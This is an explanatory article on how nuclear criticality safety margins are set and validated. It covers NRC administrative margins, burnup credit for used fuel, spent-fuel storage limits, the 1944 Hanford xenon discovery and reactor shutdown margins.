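Experiments can also support a smaller margin if they are nearly indistinguishable from the plant's system in shape, materials and neutron energies. Representative experiments alone don't justify a reduction, because every validation needs them. The NRC's example is finished reactor fuel in water, for which experimenters have tested fuel with nearly the same pellets, cladding, spacing and enrichment. A validation that relies on this similarity to reduce the margin should cover only that kind of fuel.

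Each important material should affect k at least as strongly in the experiments as in the plant. If a few experiments contain only a trace of some absorber, an error in the data for that absorber will barely show in the results, and the analyst may conclude that the data are good. Damage or partial flooding can also change a system so much that the experiments no longer match it, so reviewers have to check abnormal conditions separately.

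Sometimes engineers know that a system is subcritical without relying on the calculation. One example is a single finished fuel assembly in water, because engineers have long experience with these assemblies in reactors and the relevant data for slow neutrons are very accurate. The NRC allows a significantly smaller administrative margin here because other evidence would contradict a mistaken calculation. The smaller margin is justified only if the object stays as it is. Finished fuel has a stable form and goes through strict quality checks, whereas a powder or a solution can shift into an arrangement nobody has studied.

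### Sensitive systems and unlikely conditions

How strongly k responds to small changes affects the margin too. If k depends on many independent quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, each with its own uncertainty δx, the uncertainty in k is given by

(δk)² = Σ (∂k/∂xᵢ)² (δxᵢ)²

Each term multiplies a sensitivity by an uncertainty, so a quantity contributes little if k hardly depends on it or if engineers know its value very accurately. Plants that handle highly enriched uranium have had larger administrative margins because its k is generally more sensitive to changes in mass and moderation. But the data for uranium-235 are much more accurate than those for uranium-238, which makes up most of low-enriched fuel, so greater sensitivity alone doesn't settle how large the margin should be.

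A sensitive system may need a larger administrative margin, because an unknown error in the calculation could have a larger effect. It may also need a wider gap between the operating limit and the safety limit, so that ordinary variation in the plant doesn't cross the safety limit. Good process control can justify narrowing that gap, but not reducing the administrative margin.

A smaller margin may still be acceptable for a condition that is unlikely to occur. An accident in that condition requires something to go wrong in the plant and the calculation to be wrong by more than its allowances. NRC reviewers may therefore approve a higher limit for abnormal conditions than for normal ones, provided that workers would promptly detect and correct the abnormality. Reviewers usually cannot quantify the chance that the calculation is wrong, so they have to judge whether the condition is unlikely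 enough to make up for the smaller margin.

Reviewers may ask for a larger margin if there are few similar experiments, if a group of them has an unusually low calculated k, or if the company has discarded more than about 2 per cent of its results as outliers. They also look for gaps within the data. A gap wider than a fifth of the whole range counts as a wide interpolation, and the analyst may need an additional allowance for it even though there are experiments on both sides. Reviewers should also check whether using only the most relevant experiments would give a worse bias than using them all.

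### Why statistics alone can't justify the margin

Some companies tried to avoid these judgements by justifying the administrative margin statistically. They used USLSTATS, which calculates a limit in two ways. The first method draws a confidence band around the trend in the experiments and then subtracts an administrative margin that the user chooses. The second draws a wider tolerance band and has no separate administrative margin. The companies argued that the chosen margin must be large enough if the first limit was lower than the second.

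The NRC staff told reviewers to reject the argument. Both limits come from the same experiments, so comparing them shows only that the administrative margin covers the statistical uncertainty that the wider band includes and the narrower one leaves out. The comparison can't reveal an error that neither method includes. For example, a code may have a fault that appears only with a particular way of describing geometry. If none of the benchmark models use that option, the fault has no effect on the bias, the scatter or either limit, but the company may still use the option for a real vessel. Modeling the experiments with the same code options as the plant, as the staff advised, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

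For the uranium solutions, the pooled standard deviation was 0.0056, and the bias uncertainty already allows for about two standard deviations. An administrative margin of 0.02 adds another 3.6, and a margin of 0.05 adds about nine. If the errors followed a normal distribution and nothing else could go wrong, even 0.02 would look excessive, so the case for either margin depends on errors that the distribution does not describe.

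Companies can support a smaller margin partly by using stricter statistics. For instance, they might require 95 per cent confidence that 99.9 per cent of systems, rather than the usual 95 per cent, lie above the tolerance limit. If the distribution were normal and known exactly, this would raise the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.09 and add 0.008 to the allowance for the uranium solutions. The NRC allows credit for such an addition if the company can state its size in k and commits to keeping it.

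### Dividing the margin by source of error

Whisper, the program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, replaces the single administrative margin with separate margins for the code, the nuclear data and the application. The code margin is a fixed 0.005 in k to cover undetected software errors. The data margin depends on how much uncertainties in the nuclear data affect k for the system, so it is larger where the system relies on poorly known data. The analyst chooses the application margin to cover whatever is particular to the process, such as a material with few relevant experiments.

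This division makes more of the margin depend on evidence. A flat 0.05 gives a system that relies on well-measured data the same allowance as one that relies on poor data, unless a reviewer intervenes. Whisper calculates the difference, but only as well as the published estimates of data uncertainty allow.

The other two parts still depend on judgement. The 0.005 allowance for software is only a quarter to half the size of the code errors that the NRC cited in 2006. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the NRC's example came from KENO V.a and Whisper works with the laboratory's own code, MCNP. But past errors in any code are an uncertain guide to the ones nobody has found. Whisper's data and code margins can total less than 0.05, so an analyst who relies on Whisper has to think harder about the application margin.

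### Limits for fuel storage at reactors

Fuel plants propose an administrative margin and the NRC reviews it. For fuel storage at nuclear power plants, federal regulations fix the limits directly. eCFR's *Criticality accident requirements*, section 50.68 of the NRC's rules, offers plants an alternative to maintaining a system that can detect a criticality. Analysts must assume that the racks are full of the most reactive fuel the plant may store there. The limits depend on what surrounds it:

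| Storage condition | Limit on k | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New fuel, flooded with pure water | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| New fuel, in low-density water or a similar fluid that gives the highest k | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Spent fuel in pure water, with no reliance on dissolved boron | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Spent fuel in borated water, if the plant relies on the boron | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The same spent fuel if the water contained no boron | below 1.0 | no set amount |

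For new fuel, the low-density case can be more dangerous than a full flood. Dense water between the fuel assemblies slows neutrons and absorbs many of them before they reach the next assembly, but a mist or foam can slow them while letting more through. Plants don't have to analyse either case for new fuel if their design or procedures prevent it.

Every limit in the table applies at the 95/95 level. The analyst corrects the calculated k for bias and adds the uncertainties, and the result must not exceed the limit. If the bias and uncertainties came to 0.015, for example, the calculated k could be no higher than 0.935 for a limit of 0.95, or 0.965 for a limit of 0.98.

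The requirement allows up to one case in twenty to exceed 0.95. This does not mean that a rack at its limit has a 5 per cent chance of becoming critical, because a case would have to exceed 0.95 by a further 0.05 to reach 1. That 0.05 serves as an administrative margin. If a spent fuel pool loses all its boron, the statistical allowance is the only protection the rule requires against an error in the calculation. This fits the NRC staff's reasoning about unlikely conditions at fuel plants, since the smaller margin would matter only if all the boron disappeared from the pool.

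### Pressure to reduce the margin

Margins cost money because a plant may have to store fuel further apart, process smaller batches or install more neutron absorbers to meet a lower limit on k. The NRC staff acknowledged in 2006 that the administrative margin could substantially affect storage capacity and throughput, and reported considerable interest in reducing the margin below the values they had previously approved.

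They were also concerned that faster computers and more sophisticated codes were leading analysts to build more realistic models, which often overestimate k by less than the simple ones did. A plant can lose margin this way without anyone changing its limit. If a new model removes 0.03 of conservatism and the company also cuts its administrative margin from 0.05 to 0.02, the plant can operate 0.06 closer to critical than before. The staff therefore asked for stronger technical reasons as the requested margin became smaller. A margin above 0.05 for ordinary processes would need only a cursory review, provided the validation was acceptable and the modelling practices were normal.

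The pressure has since grown, but the main numbers have not changed so far. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations. In July 2026 the agency proposed a broad rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". For fuel storage, the proposal would let plants use uranium enriched beyond the present 5 per cent, but it would keep every limit on k in section 50.68, with the same probability and confidence levels.

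More enriched fuel has a higher k, other things being equal, so under fixed limits the plant has to compensate. A 2024 study for the NRC found that existing methods, such as coating fuel with a neutron absorber or mixing in gadolinium, should be enough for enrichments up to 19.75 per cent. If these methods were not enough, the plant would have to modify its storage. The NRC had not completed this rule by 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule had become the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

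A separate proposal would relax the requirement for criticality alarms at fuel plants. According to Power Magazine, a company could get relief by showing that the laws of physics make criticality not credible. Natural uranium in ordinary water is one such system. This relief depends on the system's margin of safety, and is easier to defend than a smaller administrative margin because it doesn't require more trust in a calculation that is close to the limit.

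### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

People in the industry have sometimes called the administrative margin the "arbitrary margin", with some justification. Nobody derived 0.05 or 0.02 from a formula. Plants with different processes have received the same round number, and the NRC has approved different numbers for different plants without consistent guidance. The Oak Ridge team also could not find in the documents the original basis for some smaller allowances, such as the extra 0.01 or 0.02 for having too few experiments. A company that has to buy more storage because of such a number can reasonably ask what error it protects against.

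The NRC staff say the numbers come from experience. For decades analysts have compared calculations with experiments, and users have found and corrected faults in codes. The discrepancies have usually been no more than a few per cent in k, and the notable code errors have been about 1 to 2 per cent. This record is a reason to reject a margin of 0.001, which would be far smaller than past errors, and to think that 0.20 would be excessive for an ordinary plant with a good validation. It is little help in choosing between 0.04 and 0.05, and the staff don't claim otherwise. They describe their criteria as factors for a reviewer to weigh, and accept that the result will be partly subjective.

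Experience supports the minimum margin of 0.02 better than it supports the usual 0.05. Errors of 1 to 2 per cent have occurred, so a margin below 0.02 would not cover all the known errors. The case for 0.05 depends more on errors that nobody has found, and the staff concede that they can't entirely rule out larger ones. A long record without accidents would be only partial evidence against such errors, because many plants have used models that overestimate k by several per cent, and that extra margin could have hidden a fault in the code. As models become more realistic, the record from older ones provides weaker support for reducing the margin.

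## How changes in fuel composition are allowed for

The limits described so far apply to systems of known composition. Reactor fuel is harder to assess because its composition changes during use and for thousands of years afterwards. Before calculating k for used fuel, an analyst has to predict what the fuel contains, and that prediction has its own errors.

### What happens to fuel in a reactor

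As a power reactor runs, fission consumes the uranium-235 in its fuel, which lowers k. Some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which is fissile and raises k. Further captures turn some of the plutonium-239 into plutonium-240, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and then into plutonium-241, which is also fissile. Engineers call this build-up of new nuclides, or kinds of atomic nucleus, ingrowth.

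Fission also produces smaller nuclei, called fission products, some of which absorb neutrons strongly. The most important in a running reactor is xenon-135. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, another fission product, so it builds up over the first hours of operation. Its half-life, the time in which half of any amount decays, is about nine hours. Samarium-149 builds up over days and, because it is stable, remains in the fuel after the reactor shuts down. Many weaker absorbers accumulate for as long as the fuel is in use.

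k usually falls as the fuel is used, because the loss of uranium-235 and the build-up of absorbers lower it more than the new plutonium raises it. Engineers measure use by burnup, the energy released per tonne of the original uranium, in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t). A typical assembly might start with 4 per cent uranium-235 and leave the reactor at 40 GWd/t.

### Reactivity after discharge

Radioactive decay keeps changing k after the fuel leaves the reactor. Wagner and Parks, in *Recommendations on the Credit for Cooling Time in PWR Burnup Credit Analyses* (2003), calculated k over 100,000 years for casks of fuel from pressurised-water reactors (PWRs), the most common type of power reactor. They found two rises and two falls:

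| Time since discharge | k | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 hours | rises | Xenon-135 and other short-lived absorbers decay |
| 100 hours to 100 years | falls | Plutonium-241 (half-life 14.4 years) decays into americium-241, an absorber; europium-155 (4.7 years) decays into gadolinium-155, another absorber |
| 100 to 30,000 years | rises | Americium-241 (433 years) and plutonium-240 (6,560 years) decay |
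| 30,000 to 100,000 years | falls | Plutonium-239 (24,100 years) decays |

The decay of plutonium-241 lowers k because it removes a fissile nuclide and creates an absorber. Less than 1 per cent of the plutonium-241 is left after 100 years. Plutonium-239 decays throughout the long rise in k that follows, but this slows the rise only somewhat because plutonium-239 turns into uranium-235, which is also fissile. All these changes are larger in fuel with higher burnup.

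The analyst therefore has to choose which moment to calculate k for. Fuel goes into a storage pool soon after discharge, so NRC guidance for pools recommends using the peak in k at about 100 hours. In practice, analysts take the fuel's composition at discharge and remove the xenon-135. Plants may also count the further fall in k for fuel that has been in the pool longer, and set separate storage rules for fuel of different ages.

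For casks, the NRC's guidance at the time assumed five years of cooling and allowed only fuel at least that old. Wagner and Parks recommended letting companies assume anything from 1 to 40 years. Assuming 40 years gives a lower k and makes more fuel acceptable, but k is then close to its minimum, so it could rise above the value in the safety analysis if the cask stayed in use for more than 200 years. They suggested that a maximum of about 10 years would largely avoid this. In their best estimates, k at 10 years was higher than at the later peak for all fuel except assemblies with very little burnup for their enrichment.

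### Burnup credit

The simplest way to model used fuel is to assume that it is new. The analyst then doesn't need to know its burnup or predict its composition, and for most PWR fuel the assumption overestimates k. But it wastes space, because a cask designed for new fuel needs more absorber or wider spacing between assemblies. Burnup credit means counting the lower reactivity of used fuel, which lets a company ship the same fuel in fewer casks.

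Analysts can claim different amounts of credit. The most limited version counts only actinides, the group of heavy elements that includes uranium and plutonium. It includes the loss of uranium-235 and the build-up of plutonium, but leaves out the neutrons that fission products absorb. Wagner and Parks included nine actinide nuclides in their actinide-only calculation and 236 nuclides of all kinds in their most complete one.

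Any version requires two validations, one for the predicted composition and one for the k calculated from it. If the code that predicts the composition underestimates plutonium-239, the calculated k will be too low even if the criticality code is perfect. Critical experiments can't reveal that error, because the analyst models them with a known composition.

Oak Ridge dealt with the two validations in a pair of reports for the NRC, both titled *An Approach for Validating Actinide and Fission Product Burnup Credit Criticality Safety Analyses*.

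### Checking the predicted composition

Radulescu, Gauld and colleagues (2012) compared calculated nuclide concentrations with laboratory measurements on samples of used fuel, then converted the differences into a difference in reactivity. The conversion is necessary because the same percentage error affects reactivity much more in some nuclides than in others. A 5 per cent error in plutonium-239 could change k noticeably, while the same error in a rare, weak absorber would hardly change it. Errors in different nuclides can also add up or partly cancel.

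The measurements available in 2012 left gaps at high burnups, which was a problem because reactors now commonly use fuel for longer. *Validating Actinides and Fission Products for Burnup Credit Criticality Safety Analyses* (Ilas and Elzohery, 2023) added new Oak Ridge measurements to fill these gaps and used random sampling to convert errors in composition into an error in k. In this kind of method, the analyst repeatedly varies the nuclide concentrations by amounts consistent with the measurements and recalculates k each time. The average shift in k gives the bias, and the spread gives its uncertainty.

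For the PWR fuel system studied, the uncertainty in k was lower overall than in the NRC's 2012 guidance. The new measurements covered a range that the old ones had missed, and the required allowance shrank.

### Checking k for used fuel

The criticality calculation is harder to validate because no laboratory critical experiment contains uranium, plutonium and fission products in the proportions found in used fuel. Scaglione, Mueller and colleagues (2012) therefore used critical experiments for the main actinides and estimates of error in the nuclear data for everything else in the second Oak Ridge report.

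The journal version by Scaglione, Mueller and Wagner describes 609 experiments. Of these, 156 came from a French programme whose fuel rods had the uranium and plutonium content of fuel burned to 37.5 GWd/t. Another French programme, run between 1998 and 2004, supplied 135 experiments that tested seven fission product nuclides, including samarium-149. The data from these 135 were commercially confidential, so companies could not expect to use them, but the Oak Ridge team could use them to test its method.

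For each experiment, the team calculated how much uncertainty in k the published uncertainties in the nuclear data should cause, and compared this with the actual error in the calculated k. If the published uncertainties were accurate and there were no other sources of error, about 67 per cent of the errors should have been within one standard deviation.

| Experiments | Number | Errors within one standard deviation |
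|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 124 | 98% |
| Mixed uranium and plutonium | 194 | 71% |
| French rods imitating used fuel | 156 | 98% |
| French fission product programme | 135 | 100% |

Overall, 90 per cent were within one standard deviation. The team concluded that the data uncertainties were probably overestimated, and that analysts could use them as a cautious estimate of bias where experiments were missing. Several groups of mixed uranium and plutonium experiments fell outside the expected range, which the team attributed to inconsistencies in their descriptions.

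The percentages are weaker evidence than 609 independent experiments would provide, because almost half of the experiments came from the two French programmes, and experiments run in series can share errors. One standard deviation is also a much weaker standard than 95/95, so the method depends on the published uncertainties being too large.

The evidence is better for the main actinides, which account for nearly all of the uncertainty in k that comes from nuclear data. The team found enough suitable experiments to validate these nuclides in the usual way. But only the French rods had a similarity coefficient above 0.9 for the PWR systems. No experiment reached 0.8 for a storage pool holding boiling-water reactor fuel, so the team could not calculate a bias for it from similar experiments.

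The team also tried to test its approach directly on the fission products. An error that appears in an experiment may be larger or smaller in a cask, so they scaled each one by the sensitivity of k to that fission product's nuclear data:

bias in the cask or pool = Σ (sensitivity in the cask or pool ÷ sensitivity in the experiment) × bias in the experiment

They scaled by sensitivity rather than by how much the fission product lowers k, because an error in the data for a strong absorber may have little effect on an experiment that contains a lot of it but a larger effect in the cask.

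The resulting biases were no larger than their uncertainties, but Scaglione and colleagues acknowledged that the uncertainties were too large for the test to confirm or refute the method. The main support for using data uncertainties on fission products therefore comes from the broader comparison across all 609 experiments.

### The 1.5 and 3 per cent allowances

The NRC adopted the approach in guidance for casks in September 2012. The analyst calculates the combined effect on k, called the worth, of the fission products and minor actinides, such as neptunium-237, that lack good experiments. The analyst then allows for an error of 1.5 or 3 per cent of that worth, depending on the code and nuclear data, in addition to the bias and uncertainty for the main actinides.

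Suppose these nuclides lower the calculated k by 0.08. An allowance of 1.5 per cent of that reduction is 0.0012, and 3 per cent is 0.0024. The company therefore keeps at least 97 per cent of the reduction, whereas it would lose all of it if it left the nuclides out.

Under the guidance, analysts may use such a small allowance only if the cask resembles the reference design in the Oak Ridge study and the nuclides' total worth doesn't exceed 0.1 in k. The allowance is therefore never more than 0.0015 or 0.003.

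In *Bias Estimates Used in Lieu of Validation of Fission Products* (2015), Mueller, Marshall and colleagues examined whether the lower figure could apply more widely. They calculated the worth of these nuclides with Oak Ridge's SCALE codes and with MCNP, using three generations of the main American nuclear data library. The results supported using 1.5 per cent with either code, under the same conditions. This is good evidence that an allowance developed for one code also suits the other. But comparing the codes can't reveal an error in nuclear data that both use, so the size of the allowance still depends on the 2012 analysis.

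An undetected error in these data could change k by much more than the allowance. If the nuclides had a calculated worth of 0.1 but absorbed 20 per cent less than expected, k would be about 0.02 higher than the analyst thought. The allowance would cover at most 0.003 of this, and the administrative margin would have to cover the rest.

### Fuel in storage pools

The critical experiments used to validate calculations for storage pools contain no fission products, and those used for casks have the same gap. Analysts have traditionally handled it differently in the two cases. For casks, they often took actinide-only credit. Pools that hold fuel close together need credit for fission products as well, so analysts include it and add a margin for the weak validation. That margin also has to cover poorly validated actinides.

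Before the newer methods, analysts usually chose such a margin by engineering judgement, by varying the uncertain quantities to see how much k changed, or both. According to Scaglione and colleagues, they often had to use a larger margin because they lacked a good quantitative basis for a smaller one. The data-based method can therefore reduce the margin without making the fuel less reactive. Whether the smaller margin is safe depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are.

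### Leaving absorbers out

An analyst who can't validate an absorber can leave it out of the calculation. The calculated k is then higher, and an error in the absorber's data cannot make the fuel look safer than it is. Early NRC guidance for casks took this approach, limiting credit to actinides, burnup of up to 40 GWd/t and five years of cooling. It also excluded fuel that had used burnable absorbers, which are materials added to new fuel to lower its reactivity. Companies could load fuel with a higher burnup, but had to treat it as though it had reached only 40 GWd/t.

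The drawback of actinide-only credit is lost capacity. Crediting fission products too would help high-capacity casks accept most discharged PWR fuel. Leaving out fission products gives up that benefit to avoid a possible error that may be much smaller than the benefit.

Leaving an absorber out of the calculation is cautious only if its sole effect is to absorb neutrons in the stored fuel. An absorber that was in the reactor may also have changed the fuel's composition. It removes slow neutrons, so a larger share of those remaining are faster ones, which uranium-238 can capture as they slow down. This produces more plutonium, which stays in the fuel after the absorber has burned away.

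*Impact of integral burnable absorbers on PWR burnup credit criticality safety analyses*, a 2001 conference paper, shows that assemblies with most types of absorber built into the fuel were less reactive throughout their use than the same assemblies without them, so ignoring the absorber was slightly cautious. The exception was IFBA, which left the fuel more reactive at discharge, so analysts have to include it in their model of the fuel's history.

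Even treating used fuel as new can be unsafe. Many assemblies for boiling-water reactors contain gadolinium, a strong absorber that burns away early in operation. As it disappears, k rises, usually peaking before 20 GWd/t. Modelling the assembly as new, with its gadolinium, would underestimate the maximum k, so analysts usually model the composition at the peak.

Burnup varies along the length of an assembly, so a single average can also mislead. Wagner and Parks found that assuming uniform burnup overstated how much k falls during cooling. *Recommendations for Addressing Axial Burnup in the PWR Burnup Credit Analyses*, an Oak Ridge study, searched a database of burnup profiles for those that gave the highest k, so that analysts could base their calculations on unfavourable profiles.

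All of these calculations assume that the right fuel is in the cask. Burnup credit typically produces a loading curve, which gives the minimum burnup for each initial enrichment. Loading an assembly with too little burnup would make the actual k higher than the calculated one, however well the codes had been validated. The American standard on fuel handling allowed companies to establish burnup either by measuring it or by analysing and verifying the fuel's history. NRC's draft guide *Nuclear Criticality Safety Standards for Nuclear Materials Outside Reactor Cores* (2017) proposed a stricter rule, under which a company would have to either measure burnup or both analyse the effects of loading the wrong assembly and adopt extra procedures to make that less likely.

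### Xenon at Hanford in 1944

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, underwent a change in composition that its designers had not foreseen. The chemical company Du Pont built the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, and it first went critical on 26 September 1944. When operators raised the power to about 9 megawatts, reactivity fell sharply and the chain reaction stopped.

The operators first suspected that boron solution, an absorber, had leaked from the safety rods, but they found no leak. They also considered moisture in the gas around the core and cooling water leaking into the graphite. The timing suggested radioactive decay instead. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Crawford Greenewalt of Du Pont plotted the measurements, and the physicist John Wheeler proposed that radioactive iodine was decaying into xenon, a strong absorber. By 3 October the engineers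 had identified the absorber as xenon-135, and Walter Zinn had reproduced the effect in a reactor near Chicago.

Bankoff (2004), an engineer who took part in the start-up, recalls in a letter, *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, that the designers calculated a minimum of about 1,500 fuel channels for start-up, which proved nearly correct. But they had based the calculation on measurements taken at or close to zero power, where too little xenon forms to notice. An earlier reactor at Oak Ridge had run at higher power, but temperature changes there had masked xenon's effect.

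The B Reactor could still run because Du Pont had built 2,004 channels, about a third more than the calculated minimum. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, the head of Du Pont's design work, who followed the normal chemical engineering practice of adding spare capacity. In recollections published by the Nuclear Museum, a Du Pont physicist says that he and George Graves proposed the increase because they feared the reactor would not reach its design power of 250 megawatts. Neither account suggests that anyone chose the number with xenon in mind. Some of the project's scientists in Chicago had argued that such caution only caused delays.

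Operators added fuel in stages. With 1,003 channels loaded in early October, the reactor ran at 10 to 15 megawatts. About 400 of the spare channels had no water fittings, so workers had to install the fittings before using those channels. The reactor reached 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945 with 2,002 channels loaded.

It had therefore used almost the entire margin. Bankoff puts the number of channels needed for steady power slightly lower, at about 1,950, which is still 30 per cent above the original minimum. If xenon had absorbed neutrons much more strongly, the spare channels would not have been enough. Their success shows that spare capacity can protect against an unknown effect, but not that a third was the right amount.

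The spare channels helped keep the reactor critical, whereas a subcritical margin is meant to prevent criticality. Xenon had pushed k below 1, and the operators needed more fuel to bring it back. In a storage pool, an unexpected absorber would move the fuel further from criticality, while extra fuel could bring it closer. Even in the B Reactor, the added fuel remained when the xenon decayed, so the control rods had to be able to hold k below 1 without xenon.

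## How an operating reactor is kept able to shut down

A running power reactor is critical, so engineers keep a reserve called the shutdown margin. This is how far subcritical the reactor would be, measured in reactivity, if every control rod were inserted except the strongest, which stays fully out. Control rods absorb neutrons, and in a pressurised-water reactor they drop into the core when the reactor trips, or shuts down rapidly. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), the margin must exist at all times, even while the reactor is critical, and is typically required to be between 1 and 5 per cent.

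### The reactivity balance

When the power drops from full, the fuel and water cool, which usually raises k. The rods have to cancel this increase before they provide any margin.

The *Millstone Power Station Unit 3 Safety Analysis Report* (2022) gives typical figures for a pressurised-water reactor with 61 control rods, each a cluster of 24 thin absorber rods. A cycle is the period between refuellings.

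| Per cent reactivity | Start of first cycle | End of first cycle | End of a typical later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of all rods | 8.95 | 8.49 | 7.91 |
| Without the strongest rod | 7.64 | 7.35 | 6.68 |
| After a 10 per cent allowance for error | 6.88 | 6.62 | 6.01 |
| Reactivity the rods must offset | 2.55 | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| Shutdown margin | 4.33 | 3.01 | 2.26 |
| Required margin | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

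At the start of the first cycle, the 2.55 per cent that the rods must offset has four parts. The fuel contributes 1.35 as it cools, because cooler uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons. The water adds 0.20 as it cools, and a shift in where the core produces its power adds 0.50. The last 0.50 allows for rods that are already partly inserted during normal operation, since the inserted part can't contribute again at shutdown. By the end of the cycle the water's contribution grows to 1.14, which is the main reason the margin shrinks.

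A shutdown margin of 1.3 per cent corresponds to a k of about 0.987, much closer to critical than the 0.95 limit for stored fuel. The reactor calculation has the advantage of starting from a known state, because the physical k is 1 just before the trip, even if the code calculates a different value. An error that shifts k by the same amount before and after the trip cancels out, so only errors in the calculated change in k matter. A storage pool has no such reference point. When Millstone's reactor is open for refuelling, the plant keeps k at or below 0.95, as it does for stored fuel.

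### Stuck rods and wrong calculations

Leaving out the strongest rod allows for a mechanical failure, while the 10 per cent allowance covers error in the calculated worth of the rods that do go in. If a rod jams, the allowance for calculation error is still intact. In the last column of the table, the two deductions are 1.23 and 0.67 per cent respectively.

The figures in that column also show how far the calculation could overestimate the rods' strength before the margin was lost. If the other entries are correct and the strongest rod is jammed, the remaining rods could be 24 per cent weaker than calculated before the margin fell below 1.3 per cent, and 44 per cent weaker before it disappeared. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) for nuclear power plants lists reasons why the rods' actual strength might differ from the calculated value, including manufacturing tolerances, errors in the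 method and gradual loss of the absorber.

If operators know that a rod will not drop, they must subtract its worth when they calculate the shutdown margin, and still assume that another rod of maximum worth stays out. This rule appears in *Shutdown Margin (SDM)*, part of the explanatory notes to the operating rules for the US EPR, a pressurised-water design. The rule therefore reserves the stuck-rod allowance for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

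The allowance covers only one rod, but a common cause can affect several. The NRC's *Bulletin 96-01* (1996) describes a December 1995 trip at the South Texas plant in which three rods stopped about 10 centimetres short of full insertion. At Wolf Creek the next month, five rods stopped between 10 and 29 centimetres short, and operators started emergency boration, the rapid addition of boron to the cooling water. All five drifted in within 78 minutes. In later tests, eight rods failed to insert fully, and one stopped about 1.4 metres short.

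The affected rods were all in fuel assemblies with high burnup. Tests at a third plant, North Anna, found much more friction on rods in assemblies above 45 GWd/t. Using the fuel for longer had therefore affected the equipment meant to shut the reactor down, as well as the fuel's reactivity.

Most of the rods had gone nearly all the way in, and the plants had kept an adequate shutdown margin. NRC staff had found in an earlier evaluation of rods that stopped short at other reactors that leaving every rod 15 centimetres short would add less reactivity than leaving the strongest one fully out. The allowance for one stuck rod can therefore cover many rods stopping slightly short. It might not cover several rods stuck high in the core, and the rod that stopped 1.4 metres short made that possibility harder to dismiss. The NRC asked all plants with Westinghouse-designed reactors to measure rod drop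 times during 1996 and to check after every trip that the rods had gone in.

US regulations also require a second, independent means of controlling reactivity that uses a different design. In pressurised-water reactors this is the boron system. Operators at Wolf Creek could use it because it does not depend on the rods moving freely.

### Where the required margin comes from

For the US EPR, the required margin comes mainly from the analysis of a broken steam pipe. Escaping steam draws heat out of the reactor's cooling water, and the colder water raises k. The worst case for the fuel starts at zero power near the end of the cycle, when k responds most strongly to cooling.

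According to *Shutdown Margin (SDM)*, the reactor may return to power after such a break even though the rods have gone in. In that case, the margin limits the damage to the fuel. Regulators accept some fuel damage in rare accidents if radiation doses outside the plant stay within limits. Fuel factories, by contrast, must prevent criticality itself. The shutdown margin also has a more specific basis than the factories' administrative margin of 0.05, because engineers can calculate how much reactivity a particular accident would add.

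### Boron and the limits on rods

The table describes a hot reactor shortly after a trip. Over the following days the plant may cool to room temperature, and the xenon in the fuel decays. Both changes raise k, but slowly enough for operators to respond by adding boron.

At full power in its first cycle, the Millstone reactor needs 1,398 parts per million (ppm) of boron in its water if the fuel contains no xenon, but only 1,038 ppm once xenon has reached its normal operating level. The xenon therefore reduces reactivity as much as 360 ppm of boron would, or by about 2.7 to 4.0 per cent, depending on how much each ppm of boron reduces it. If operators added no boron after a trip, the decay of the xenon would eventually use up most of the 4.33 per cent margin at the start of that cycle.

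*FSAR Chapter 3*, from the safety report for the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes how operators inject boric acid after a shutdown to compensate for cooling and xenon decay. The injection system must add the acid fast enough to maintain the shutdown margin while the reactor cools at its design rate.

During a cycle the fuel loses reactivity, so operators gradually dilute the boron to keep the reactor critical. In a typical later cycle at Millstone, the boron concentration falls by about 100 ppm per GWd/t of burnup and is close to zero by the end. Adjusting the boron lets the rods stay almost fully out, which keeps their worth available for a trip.

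Operators could also use dilution to raise the power while leaving the rods deep in the core. The reactor would appear to run normally, but the rods might have too little worth left to shut it down. Plants therefore limit how far the rods may be inserted at each power level, and at Millstone an alarm warns operators when the rods approach the limit. As long as the rods stay within these limits, the shutdown margin calculated for the cycle should be available, so operators of a running reactor verify it by checking rod positions.

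### Testing the prediction on the real core

After each refuelling, the core contains a new mixture of fresh and used fuel, and engineers predict its behaviour before startup. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), the model operating rules for Westinghouse plants, require operators to check, in the four hours before the reactor becomes critical, that the rod position at which they expect criticality is within the insertion limits.

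Start-up physics tests then compare the core with the design calculations. The ISO (2022) standard covers the reactivity balance, the effect of temperature, power distribution and control rod worth. The American Nuclear Society standard on which it is based requires testers to judge the results by criteria set beforehand, so they can't loosen a criterion after seeing a bad result.

Testers measure rod worth by slowly diluting the boron while inserting a group of rods to keep the reactor close to critical. Instruments convert the changes in neutron level into reactivity. Testers can then infer the worth of other groups by swapping them with the first.

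The *Millstone Power Station Unit 3 Safety Analysis Report* includes results from another, smaller plant:

| Group of rods | Measured worth | Calculated worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 1.885% | 1.893% | +0.4% |
| Group A | 1.530% | 1.649% | +7.8% |
| Shutdown group | 3.050% | 2.917% | −4.4% |

The errors nearly cancel, so the calculated total is within 0.1 per cent of the measured one. But the calculation overestimated one group by almost 8 per cent, which is a reason to keep an allowance of around 10 per cent even when the totals agree closely.

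Newer codes can be more accurate. For the first start-up of Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, ORNL researchers compared measurements with results from VERA, a set of reactor simulation codes. The boron concentration at first criticality differed by 2 ppm, the total rod worth by 0.7 per cent, and the worth of the least accurately predicted group of rods by 3.0 per cent. The boron concentrations agreed less well later, when the reactor was producing power.

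The measurements can be wrong too. Blake built a computer model of a core and its instruments to investigate anomalous results from several start-up tests. He could switch measurement errors on and off in the model to see which ones reproduced the anomalies.

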